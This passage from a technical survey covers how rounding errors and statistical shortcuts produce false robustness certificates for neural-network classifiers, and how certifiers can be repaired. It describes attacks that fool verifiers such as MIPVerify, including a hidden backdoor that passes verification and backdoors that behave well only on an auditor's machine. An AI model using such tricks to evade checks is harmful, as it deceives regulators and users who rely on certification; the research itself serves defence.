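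Two of the paper's other policies break the theorem's conditions because they rescale each noisy waveform to the RMS value or the peak of the clean one. The base classifier then uses information about the clean input, so it is no longer one fixed function of the noisy copy. Suppose a classifier returns class A if the RMS value is above 0.999995 and class B otherwise. Every rescaled noisy copy of a one-second recording with RMS value 1 gets class A. With σ = 0.0025 and 10,000 votes, the certified radius is 0.008. Turning down the recording's volume by one part in 100,000 moves it by only 0.0013, but every noisy copy is then rescaled to an RMS value of 0.99999 and gets class B. Rescaling to one fixed value for all recordings would avoid this problem.

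### Certifiers that analyse the network

Many other certifiers work from the network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. They prove that no input within the radius can change the class, usually assuming that the network computes in real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its internal calculations, so it computes a different function from the one in the proof, and the certificate can be false.

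Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this difference in MIPVerify. MIPVerify is a complete verifier, which means that it should either prove robustness or find a counterexample. It measures perturbations by the largest change to any colour value. A complete verifier has no safety margin, so an attacker can look for images that it can only just certify. Jia and Rinard did this in three steps:

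1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify barely proves it robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Find the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to changing its answer.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the rounding errors change the class.

Attacks on small convolutional networks found adversarial images in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, tested with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Each implementation needed its own attack because its rounding errors were different.

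An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a robust image, and this conservatism can offset small errors. One such verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still got a false certificate from CROWN by building a network for the purpose. One of this network's units never quite switches on in real arithmetic, but rounding can switch it on. They also warn against verifying a network at a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999 to allow for rounding errors, because a network can be built to magnify those errors by any factor.

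In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network whose behavior depends on the order in which one unit adds its terms. In double precision, 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, while 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1 gives 1. The unit adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify got 0. MIPVerify therefore wrongly reported that the class stayed the same throughout the input range. This happened with all three solvers they tried and in all 8,500 parameter settings.

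A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but spreading it over 50 layers leaves weights of about 2. More than 95% of these disguised networks still made all three solvers give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues also used the switch to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier, triggered by a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, which no MNIST image has. The altered network passes verification exactly as the original does. Perturbing the weights very slightly disables this particular attack.

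Smoothing runs the network and counts its actual outputs, so it would avoid MIPVerify's error as long as the certifying computer adds numbers in the same order as the deployed one. Murray describes later backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the summation order or the arithmetic precision. A vendor could use one to make a network behave well on the regulator's computer and badly on the customer's, and a smoothing certificate from the regulator's computer would give no protection.

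### False certificates from a formally verified certifier

Lipschitz certifiers are incomplete, and their bounds are usually quite loose. They calculate a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change, where the margin is the top class's score minus another class's score. If the margin is greater than Lε for every other class, no input change of length ε or less can alter the predicted class. The certifiers that Murray studied use one L for the whole input space, so near most images it is larger than necessary.

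Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors to stay very small in networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, because such networks do not magnify errors much. Murray tested this with the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. The certifier calculates its bounds in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

The first search was for a counterexample at any radius. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and then bisected back towards the image to find two nearly identical inputs with different classes. Murray stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each of three single-precision networks, which classified MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The certificates' radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. With the same networks in half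 precision, the radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. The largest is equivalent to changing one colour value by about two brightness levels.

Murray then attacked every certified test image at each network's standard radius, allowing only 8-bit images as counterexamples. The search found none. It could have missed some, but the result fits Voráček and Hein's expectation for ordinary networks.

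The deviation between the rounded and exact outputs grew about a millionfold when Murray altered the MNIST network's biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer and chose output-layer biases that cancel this amount. In real arithmetic, this hardly changes the network. In single precision, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the hidden layer loses most of the digits in its signal, and subtracting the large constant later does not restore them.

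| Network | Radius | Added bias | False certificates, original network | False certificates, altered network | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 0 found | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 0 found | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 0 found | 370 | 7.9% |

Altering the MNIST network reduced its accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. The certifier cannot detect the change because biases do not affect L. A small Lipschitz constant therefore does not protect against someone who controls the weights.

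### A check that allows for rounding

Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger L, which only multiplies their distance, cannot bound the shift. Murray keeps L for the exact network and calculates a separate bound on the rounding error.

Let D_ℓ be an upper bound on the distance between the rounded and exact outputs of layer ℓ, valid for every input within ε of x. The input itself is exact, so D₀ = 0. After that,

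D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

The factor α_ℓ limits how much the layer can magnify the error in its input. It is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can multiply a vector's length. The term β_ℓ accounts for the layer's own rounding errors and grows with the number of values the layer sums and the maximum size of its inputs. For a sum of n products and a bias in single precision, the relative error is at most about (n + 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.00018 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network.

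This error bound holds however the additions are ordered or grouped. The theory does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific kernels. The error formulas fail if a number becomes too large to store, so the program also checks at every layer that this cannot happen. Murray extends the bound to systems such as TensorFlow, which in single precision replaces results smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero.

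The last layer turns these bounds into a limit on the error in the margin, which the check needs twice. The margin m̂ that the program observes at x may be too high by up to E_x. Between x and another input in the ball, the exact margin can fall by up to Lε. The network then rounds its calculation for that second input, which can lower the margin by up to E_ball. The certificate is sound if, for every other class,

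m̂ − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

For example, an observed margin of 1.00 is enough if Lε is 0.90 and the two error limits are 0.04 and 0.05.

These limits assume the worst case at every layer, so they can be much larger than the real errors. To get a tighter E_x, the program can run the network on x in double precision before deployment, measure how far the single-precision output is from the double-precision one, and add the much smaller error limit of the double-precision run. The same run also shows how large each layer's values are, which tightens E_ball.

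The method depends on upper bounds for the spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues calculated these with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone. Murray's version does the main calculation in double precision and adds an allowance for its rounding errors. It takes 19.5 seconds for the entire network.

### The cost of the repair

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. On the networks with altered biases, rounding errors can be large, and the certifier's bound has to cover the worst case. It therefore certified no images at the standard radii, even though some may well be robust.

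Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to Murray that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. ERAN's method bounds each unit above and below in terms of the previous layer. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each tool certified. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version.

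| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, worst-case bounds | Murray, with measurements | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

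Allowing for rounding lowers the certified accuracy of Murray's method by at most three percentage points on four of the networks, but by more than half on CIFAR-10. The EMNIST ByClass network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network and loses less than a point, so the architecture doesn't explain the loss. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the allowance Lε grows with the radius. The CIFAR-10 task combines large inputs with a small radius, so the rounding allowance is about as large as Lε, compared with only 8% of Lε on EMNIST ByClass.

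The drop in the share of certified inputs also grows with layer width. On a particle physics dataset, it rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points when the layers were widened from 128 to 1,024 units. With the double-precision measurements, it never exceeded 1.4 points.

The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN limits the largest change to any one input value, so Murray gave it a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball, which is a smaller region to certify. The single-precision column comes from a version of ERAN that Murray modified to leave out part of the rounding error. Without the modification, ERAN's single-precision mode certified 90.5% on MNIST and practically nothing on the other four networks. ERAN does better than Murray's method on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is ahead only when rounding is ignored. Accounting for rounding reduces ERAN's results more because ERAN adds a rounding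 allowance to every product, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

Both tools kept all their certificates in double precision after allowing for rounding, but neither could certify anything in half precision. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the simplest estimate of the worst-case error in half precision is 150% of the size of the terms in the sum, which is too large to give a useful bound. Smoothing can still certify a half-precision network because it counts that network's votes and needs no bound on its rounding errors.

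## Counting votes and bounding the class probability

After the network has classified n noisy copies, k of them as the picked class, the program uses n and k to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's true probability p. The standard code does this correctly, but changing a single argument in a library call can produce an infinite radius or raise the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in two.

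### The Clopper-Pearson bound

If the votes are independent and come from one fixed classifier, k follows a binomial distribution. (Repeated seeds and layers that mix the copies in a batch break this condition.) The probability of getting at least k votes is

P(at least k votes) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. This probability rises with p. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals α. For any smaller p, a count as high as k would have a probability below α, so the bound excludes that p.

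The bound exceeds the true p only if k is so high that, under p, the probability of getting at least k votes is below α. The program therefore overstates p only when the votes reach the smallest such count, which happens with probability below α. The argument uses no approximation, so it works for any n fixed in advance.

For a unanimous vote, the bound is α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, nine unanimous votes give 0.464, which certifies nothing. Ten give 0.501 and a radius of 0.003σ, so a certificate needs at least ten votes.

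Clopper-Pearson requires each vote to be either for the class or against it. The Hoeffding bound, k/n − √(ln(1/α)/2n), is looser but also holds for averages of any independent values between 0 and 1, such as a network's confidence scores. The table compares the two bounds for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the class | Clopper-Pearson bound | Radius | Hoeffding bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
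| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.24σ | 0.5941 | 0.24σ |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 1.26σ | 0.8941 | 1.25σ |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29σ | 0.9841 | 2.15σ |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 3.00σ | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.9941 | 2.52σ |

Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same 0.0059 from every vote share, although a share close to 1 varies much less from sample to sample than a share near one half. Φ⁻¹ is also very steep near 1, so subtracting too much matters most for the largest radii. Hoeffding's bound would need about 724 million unanimous votes to reach 3.81σ. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that no deterministic bound with the same guarantee is tighter than Clopper-Pearson.

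### Shortcuts that fail when the vote is unanimous

The most basic mistake is to use the raw vote share k/n as if it were p. For 90,000 votes out of 100,000, this raises the radius only from 1.26σ to 1.28σ, but the share exceeds p in about half of all runs, so the failure probability is about 0.5 instead of 0.001. For a unanimous vote, the share is 1 and the radius is infinite, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

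A normal approximation looks more careful. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error,

k/n − 3.09 √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n),

where 3.09 is the multiple for α = 0.001. When all the votes agree, the standard error is zero, so the program again reports an infinite radius. Suppose the true p is 0.99999, which supports a radius of 4.26σ. All 100,000 votes then agree 37% of the time. If p is 0.999999, they agree 90% of the time, so the failure probability can come arbitrarily close to 1. With one dissenting vote, the approximation gives 3.94σ, while the correct radius is 3.74σ.

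This mistake is easy to make because the normal approximation is the default in statsmodels, the library that the standard code uses. Clopper-Pearson requires the argument `method="beta"`. According to the documentation, most of the other methods fall short of the stated confidence in some cases. There seems to be no published report of a smoothing program that left the argument out, so the errors above are calculated rather than observed.

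### Which α the library expects

A certificate needs only a lower bound, but `method="beta"` returns a lower and an upper limit and allows each to fail with probability α/2. The code in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* therefore doubles α and keeps only the lower limit:

`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

This is correct, and Microsoft's copy has the same line. A programmer who leaves out the doubling gets a slightly cautious radius, 3.79σ instead of 3.81σ for a unanimous vote. The opposite mistake, doubling α when it should not be doubled, may become more common because the development version of statsmodels adds a one-sided option that release 0.14.4 lacks. If a programmer switches to that option and keeps the doubled α, the failure probability becomes 0.002 and the largest radius becomes 3.84σ.

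Confusing α with the confidence level 1 − α does much more damage. If a program passes 0.999 to the two-sided function as `alpha`, the lower limit is wrong about half the time for a typical p, and a unanimous vote gives a radius of 4.35σ. A simulation with a known p would quickly reveal the error. The mistake is easy to make because the pseudocode in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* passes 1 − α to the bounding function, while the Python code passes α, and a comment in Microsoft's copy describes that α as "the confidence level".

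*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) contains the same confusion. It sets α to 0.01 and states that each certificate therefore holds with probability 99.9%, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. For 10,000 unanimous votes under Gaussian noise, the radius would be 3.31σ at α = 0.01 and 3.20σ at α = 0.001. The error may be only in the text, because the paper does not specify which value the program used.

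α also affects the accuracy figures that papers report, because a few of the certificates they count may be false. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives a formula for a safe lower limit. For 500 images, with α = 0.001 and a 0.1% chance that the limit itself fails, it lowers a certified accuracy of 49% to 48.0%. The paper calls the difference negligible and reports the uncorrected figures. The formula assumes independent failures, so it does not apply when a whole test set shares one set of noise.

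### Choosing a class and testing it on the same votes

Suppose a program skips the separate selection votes and uses the same 100,000 votes to pick the class and to bound its probability. The worst case is an image for which two classes each have probability 1/2. If the program had chosen one of them beforehand, its bound would exceed 1/2 with probability α. Because it instead picks the class with more votes, it issues a false certificate if the bound for either class exceeds 1/2, so the failure probability is 2α.

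More classes do not make this worse, because at most two can have probability 1/2, and less probable classes are far less likely to pass. The false radii are also tiny, nearly always below 0.005σ with 100,000 votes. If one class is clearly ahead, both procedures pick it, and reusing the votes does no harm. A program can therefore reuse the votes safely if it computes the bound with α/2, although this saves only 100 votes.

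The deployed classifier also has to find g's answer by voting, and the standard prediction function chooses the leading class and tests it on the same votes. The test checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the difference between the two highest counts. It is two-sided, so it allows for a lead by either class, which corrects for choosing the leader from the same votes. With α = 0.001, the function abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

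Reuse is more complicated in the longer form of the theorem, which also needs an upper bound on the probability of the most likely other class. This form can give a much larger radius. If the top class has probability 0.45 and no other exceeds 0.20, the shorter form abstains, but the longer one gives a radius of 0.36σ. In one of Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests with σ = 1, the longer form raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

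Voráček splits α between the two bounds and computes the upper bound for the class with the second-highest count. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call this an error and find it in a 2023 paper by Voráček and Hein as well. They argue that each bound may use only α/c, because the program compares all c classes to find the runner-up. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this reduces an α of 0.001 to 0.000001 per bound.

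The correction by Delattre and colleagues is valid, but it seems unnecessary when separate votes have picked the top class. Let B be the class with the highest true probability among the others. The upper bound for B fails with probability at most α/2. If another of these classes gets more votes than B, the program uses that higher count, which gives a higher upper bound, so the chosen bound is always at least as high as B's own. The probability that either this bound or the lower bound for the top class fails is therefore at most α. Delattre and colleagues require the intervals for all the classes to hold at once, for which α/2 is too large, but the certificate needs only these two bounds to hold.

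To reduce the effect of dividing α by c, Delattre and colleagues use the selection votes to put the classes into a few groups. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and the rest share one. If the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, its largest classes move into groups of their own. With three groups, each bound uses α/3. This method is also sound, but Voráček's simpler split gives at least as large a radius on the same votes, because it uses a larger share of α and never bounds several classes together.

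### Keeping the best of several noise levels

Certifying an image at several noise levels and reporting the largest radius can raise the failure probability. More noise can increase the radius or destroy the image, so a program might try σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each of the four bounds may fail with probability α = 0.001, and the largest radius is more likely than the others to be overstated, so the failure probability can reach 0.004. Using α/4 for each level corrects for this and lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.77σ. The program can also choose a level with a small separate sample, then certify only that level with fresh votes and the full α.

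Neither correction is enough if the deployed system chooses σ separately for every input, because each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier. Suppose the certificate for x uses σ = 1. At another input within the certified radius, the system may switch to σ = 0.25 and return a different class. The certificate still holds for the σ = 1 classifier, but the deployed system has an adversarial example inside the radius. Comparing noise levels over a whole test set does not cause this problem if each result uses a single σ for every input.

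### Tallies that round

Counting should be the safest step, because an integer array, like the one in Microsoft's copy of the standard code, stores votes without rounding. But a program that runs the whole network in half precision might store the votes that way too. Between 8,192 and 16,384, half precision can store only multiples of 8, so a count of 9,997 becomes 10,000.

With 10,000 noisy copies, 9,997 votes support a radius of 3.01σ, but the program rounds the count to 10,000 and reports 3.20σ. A count of 9,996, halfway between two representable numbers, also rounds up to 10,000, so up to four dissenting votes can disappear. If a class's true probability is just below the bound reported for a unanimous count, the program reports that bound about 18% of the time instead of 0.1%.

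Adding votes one at a time in half precision causes a different error. The counter stops at 2,048 because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. If the program divides by the true number of copies, 10,000, it computes a share of about 20% and abstains. If it also counts the copies in half precision, both counters stop at 2,048 and the vote looks unanimous. A class with 60% of the votes would then get a radius of 2.71σ instead of 0.21σ. With 100,000 copies, a program that totals the votes before converting them to half precision would fail more obviously, because the format cannot store numbers above 65,504.

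These are worked examples, and there seems to be no public report of a smoothing program that made either error. Integer counters avoid both.

### Drawing votes until the certificate passes

Most inputs don't need 100,000 votes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 votes are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one below 0.4 with an error rate of about two in a billion. A program could save most of its running time by computing the bound after every batch and stopping once the bound reaches the target radius.

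Checking the bound repeatedly invalidates the guarantee, because each check gives a lucky run of votes another chance to pass. Suppose the target is 3σ, which requires p to be at least 0.99865, and the true p is just below that. The program checks the ordinary bound, with α = 0.001, after every vote.

| Dissenting votes so far | Votes needed to pass | Chance of a false certificate by then |
|---|---|---|
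| 0 | 5,114 | 0.10% |
| 1 | about 6,840 | 0.17% |
| 2 | about 8,310 | 0.22% |
| 3 | about 9,670 | 0.26% |
| 4 | about 10,950 | 0.30% |
| 5 | about 12,180 | 0.34% |

Each row is a valid test on its own. A program that tries all six has more than three times the permitted failure probability, and its failure probability keeps rising as it draws more votes. If p equals the threshold, the running bound is certain to exceed it eventually, although that may take an extremely large number of votes.

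One public program for certifying images against rotations and other transformations makes this mistake. After each batch of votes, it recomputes the Clopper-Pearson bound with the full α, and it returns a certificate once the radius reaches a given target. Its comments state that the failure probability is at most α, but the repeated checks can raise it above α by an amount that depends on the batch size and the maximum number of votes. Fewer checks raise it less. When the user gives no target, the program draws all its votes before computing the bound, so the problem does not arise.

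A program may stop early to abstain, because abstaining never produces a false certificate. It may also use a small pilot sample to decide how many votes it needs, as long as it then draws that many new votes and computes the bound once.

### Staged tests

The simplest sound way to check several times is to divide α among the checks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) does this in up to s stages. The user sets a target radius in advance. At each stage, the program draws a fresh sample, larger than the last, and computes the lower bound with α/s. It stops if the bound reaches the target, or if an upper bound shows that further sampling is unlikely to help. Otherwise it continues, abstaining if it has finished the last stage. The chance that any of the s lower bounds fails is at most s × α/s = α.

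A test of this procedure on CIFAR-10 used σ = 0.25, a target radius of 0.25, and stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes. For a network trained with Gaussian noise, 75.4% of the images needed only the first stage and 3.0% reached the last. The average was about 4,900 votes per image, a twentieth of the usual 100,000, and the program certified 60.0% of the images. For an ensemble of ten networks trained with a different method, the reduction was as much as 55-fold.

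The last stage uses more than 100,000 votes to make up for the smaller α. A unanimous vote of 120,000 with α/4 gives almost exactly the same radius as a unanimous vote of 100,000 with α.

The proof does not require fresh votes at each stage. The failure probabilities can be added even when the tests share votes, so the program could keep the earlier votes and draw more.

### Confidence sequences

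Voráček's methods do keep them. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each number of votes, such that with probability at least 1 − α all of them hold. A program can therefore check the bound after every vote and stop at any point, even for a reason not planned in advance.

One construction computes a new Clopper-Pearson bound whenever the number of votes reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ votes it uses a failure probability of

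α / (k(k + 1)).

These shares add up to α however long the program runs, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all terms but the first cancel. Between checks, the last bound still applies. The shares shrink slowly. At 131,072 votes, k is 17 and the share is α/306. A unanimous vote of that size gives 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a single test planned in advance. In the experiments, Voráček checked more often, each time the sample had grown by 10%, and used a similar schedule that also adds up to α.

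A second construction gives each possible value of p a hypothetical gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if that p were the true value. If that p is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.001, the program therefore excludes every p whose gambler has reached 1,000 units.

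After H votes for the class out of t, the gambler bets a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on another vote for it and the rest on a vote against it. Adding ½ to each count keeps the gambler from losing everything on the first vote that breaks a unanimous run. The bets do not depend on which p the program is testing, so it can play the game once and compute the wealth for every p from the same record. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the bound gives a radius of 3.65σ. This is 0.16σ smaller than the standard bound gives, because the program is allowed to stop at any time.

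Voráček measured how many votes each method needed, on average, to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a given radius. These results are for σ = 1 and two separately trained copies of the same network:

| Network and radius | Staged tests | Powers-type schedule | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First, 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First, 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
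| Second, 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Second, 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Second, 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

The staged tests needed 1.2 to 3.7 times as many votes as betting. They can stop only at fixed sizes, so an image that just misses at 1,000 votes needs another 10,000. The results differ nearly as much between the two networks as between the methods, so the exact ratios are only a rough guide. All three methods use far fewer than 100,000 votes, but they stop once they have settled whether the image reaches the target radius and do not look for the largest one.

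Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, use a method of the same family and report a 20-fold reduction in samples compared with traditional methods. A small auxiliary model uses each image to predict how the vote is likely to go, which gives the bets a better starting point. A wrong prediction makes the program draw more votes but does not invalidate the guarantee, because no way of betting can beat a fair game on average. The prediction must not use the votes about to be bet on.

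### A randomized bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses its full failure allowance only for certain values of p. With 100,000 votes, it can never exceed 0.99993, so for any p above that its failure probability is zero. Voráček's randomized version uses this spare allowance. The program draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and finds the p at which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

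When W = 1, this is the ordinary bound. As W decreases, the bound moves towards the one for k + 1 votes. The failure probability is now exactly α for every p, and Voráček proves that no other bound with the same guarantee does better.

The gain is largest when the vote is unanimous, because there is no higher count and the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 votes, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ if W = 0.5 and to 3.91σ if W = 0.1. If W is 0.001 or less, no value of p solves the equation, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. This is one of the failures that α allows, but a user has good reason to distrust an infinite radius.

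The same votes can now give different radii on different runs. Someone who redraws W until it is small can obtain any radius from a unanimous vote, so the program has to draw W once for each certificate and record it with the vote count. For most users, a typical gain of 0.03σ probably does not justify the added risk of cheating.

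## Computing the radius and measuring perturbations

Once the program has a lower bound p on the class probability, it only has to calculate the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, a small rounding error in p can cause a much larger error in the radius.

### Rounding close to 1

A unanimous vote of 100,000 gives p ≈ 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ. At that point Φ⁻¹ magnifies an error in p about 3,600 times. If a program stores p in half precision, where numbers just below 1 are 0.0005 apart, 0.99993 rounds to 1 and the program reports an infinite radius. It also reports an infinite radius with ten dissenting votes, although the votes then justify only 3.49σ. With eleven, p rounds down to 0.9995, which gives 3.30σ, the largest finite radius the program can report.

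In double precision, rounding p changes the radius by at most 2 × 10⁻¹³σ, which spans about 450 representable numbers. Even a perfect Φ⁻¹ routine could not remove this error because it is already in the input. The radius may come out too high or too low because the computer rounds to the nearest representable number, and the library routines for the confidence bound and Φ⁻¹ add small errors.

Storing 1 − p instead of p avoids most of the loss, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. The program can calculate 1 − p directly as an upper confidence bound on the share of dissenting votes. The radius is then −σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). The table shows the largest radius errors that rounding p or 1 − p can cause when all 100,000 votes agree.

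| Format | Program stores p | Program stores 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | Infinite | 0.0001σ |
| Single precision | 0.0001σ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸σ |
| Double precision | 2 × 10⁻¹³σ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷σ |

Rounding the radius for printing can introduce a larger error than any of the double-precision arithmetic. With σ = 0.5, the radius for a unanimous vote is 1.9057. A program that prints three significant digits shows 1.91, which overstates the radius by 0.004, tens of billions of times the error from rounding p. Programs should always round printed radii down.

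### The rounding search

Jin and colleagues developed an attack that finds false certificates even when the radius is wrong only in its last digits. Its simplest target is a linear classifier, which returns one class if w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. The exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This certificate has no safety margin. If the program calculates a radius R̃ larger than R, some points within R̃ belong to the other class. These points can be very hard to find, because the gap between R and R̃ may be only a few representable numbers wide. Ordinary gradient-based attacks miss them. Trying every combination of values is infeasible, since there are about 131,000 double-precision numbers between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³² alone, and an image has hundreds of coordinates.

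The rounding search narrows the problem down in four steps:

1. Find the direction that reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance. For a linear classifier, this direction is w or −w.
2. Calculate a perturbation of length R̃ in that direction.
3. For each coordinate of the perturbation, list its value, the next two floating-point numbers above it and the next two below. Choose one of the five at random for every coordinate, and repeat this thousands of times.
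4. Add each of the resulting perturbations to x. The attack succeeds if one of them changes the class and is no longer than R̃.

The direction is harder to find for a network with ReLU units. Near any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. If the attacker leaves out those that output zero, each class score is a linear function of the input, and the best direction is the weight vector of the target class minus that of the current class. Units may switch on or off as the input changes, so the attack moves in small steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

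### Two ways to measure success

Measuring the length of a perturbation also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues defined two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the length calculated in ordinary floating point is at most R̃, even if the true length is slightly greater. An auditor using a standard function such as NumPy's would measure the length this way. In the strong model, the attacker calculates an upper bound on the true length, and this bound must be at most R̃.

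The strong model, as described, may still leave a small gap because it bounds the length of the perturbation, while the classifier receives the rounded sum of the image and the perturbation. That sum may lie slightly further from the original image. Rounding can change a pixel value between 128 and 255 by up to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The errors that the attack exploits on MNIST are around 10⁻¹³, so rounding across many pixels could matter. A conclusive test would bound the distance between the original and perturbed images as stored.

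### Attacks on linear classifiers and network verifiers

| Target | Cases | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | 10,000 for each input size | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | 45 classifiers, about 2,000 images each | 0 to 23.24% | 0 to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, tiny network | 2,078 images | 2.6% | Not tested |
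| Mixed-integer verifier, network with positive weights | 8,406 images | 60.76% | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinary network | 9,671 images | 15.83% | Not tested |

The random classifiers had up to 100 inputs, with all weights, biases and input values drawn between −1 and 1. The success rates rose with the number of inputs and then levelled off at the values in the table, in both single and double precision. To find out why, Jin and colleagues estimated the true safe radius in double precision and compared it with the computed radius R̃. R̃ was too large in about half the cases, typically by around 10⁻¹⁵. Rounding goes up about as often as down, and in the weak model the search succeeded almost every time R̃ was too large.

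The MNIST classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), each trained to separate two digits. The search tried 5,000 neighbouring perturbations per image. In the weak model it succeeded against 44 of the 45 classifiers, with a median success rate of about 2% and a maximum of 23.24%, for the digits 1 and 5. In the strong model it succeeded against 11 classifiers, and the success rates correspond to about 15 successes in 90,000 attempts. Most of the weak-model successes therefore depended on an understated perturbation length.

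In one weak-model example, the certified radius of an image classified as 1 was 333.6087764918925. A perturbation with a calculated length of 333.6087764918924, which differs only in the 13th decimal place, changed the class to 0. Both numbers are in brightness levels, and the radius is about 1.31 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1.

A network verifier only checks whether an image is robust at a given radius, so Jin and colleagues measured the perturbation first. They moved an image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10⁻⁵ until its class changed, calculated the distance travelled and ran the verifier on the original image with exactly that distance as the radius. Every certificate it issued was false in the weak model.

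β-CROWN calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, while the mixed-integer verifier turns the question into an optimization problem for the commercial solver Gurobi. The β-CROWN test used a network with a single hidden unit that separated the digits 0 and 1, so its 2.6% says little about realistic networks. The mixed-integer tests used all ten digits and networks with 100 hidden units. One network had only positive weights in its hidden layer, which makes the best direction easy to find but reduced accuracy to 84.14%. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 96.73%.

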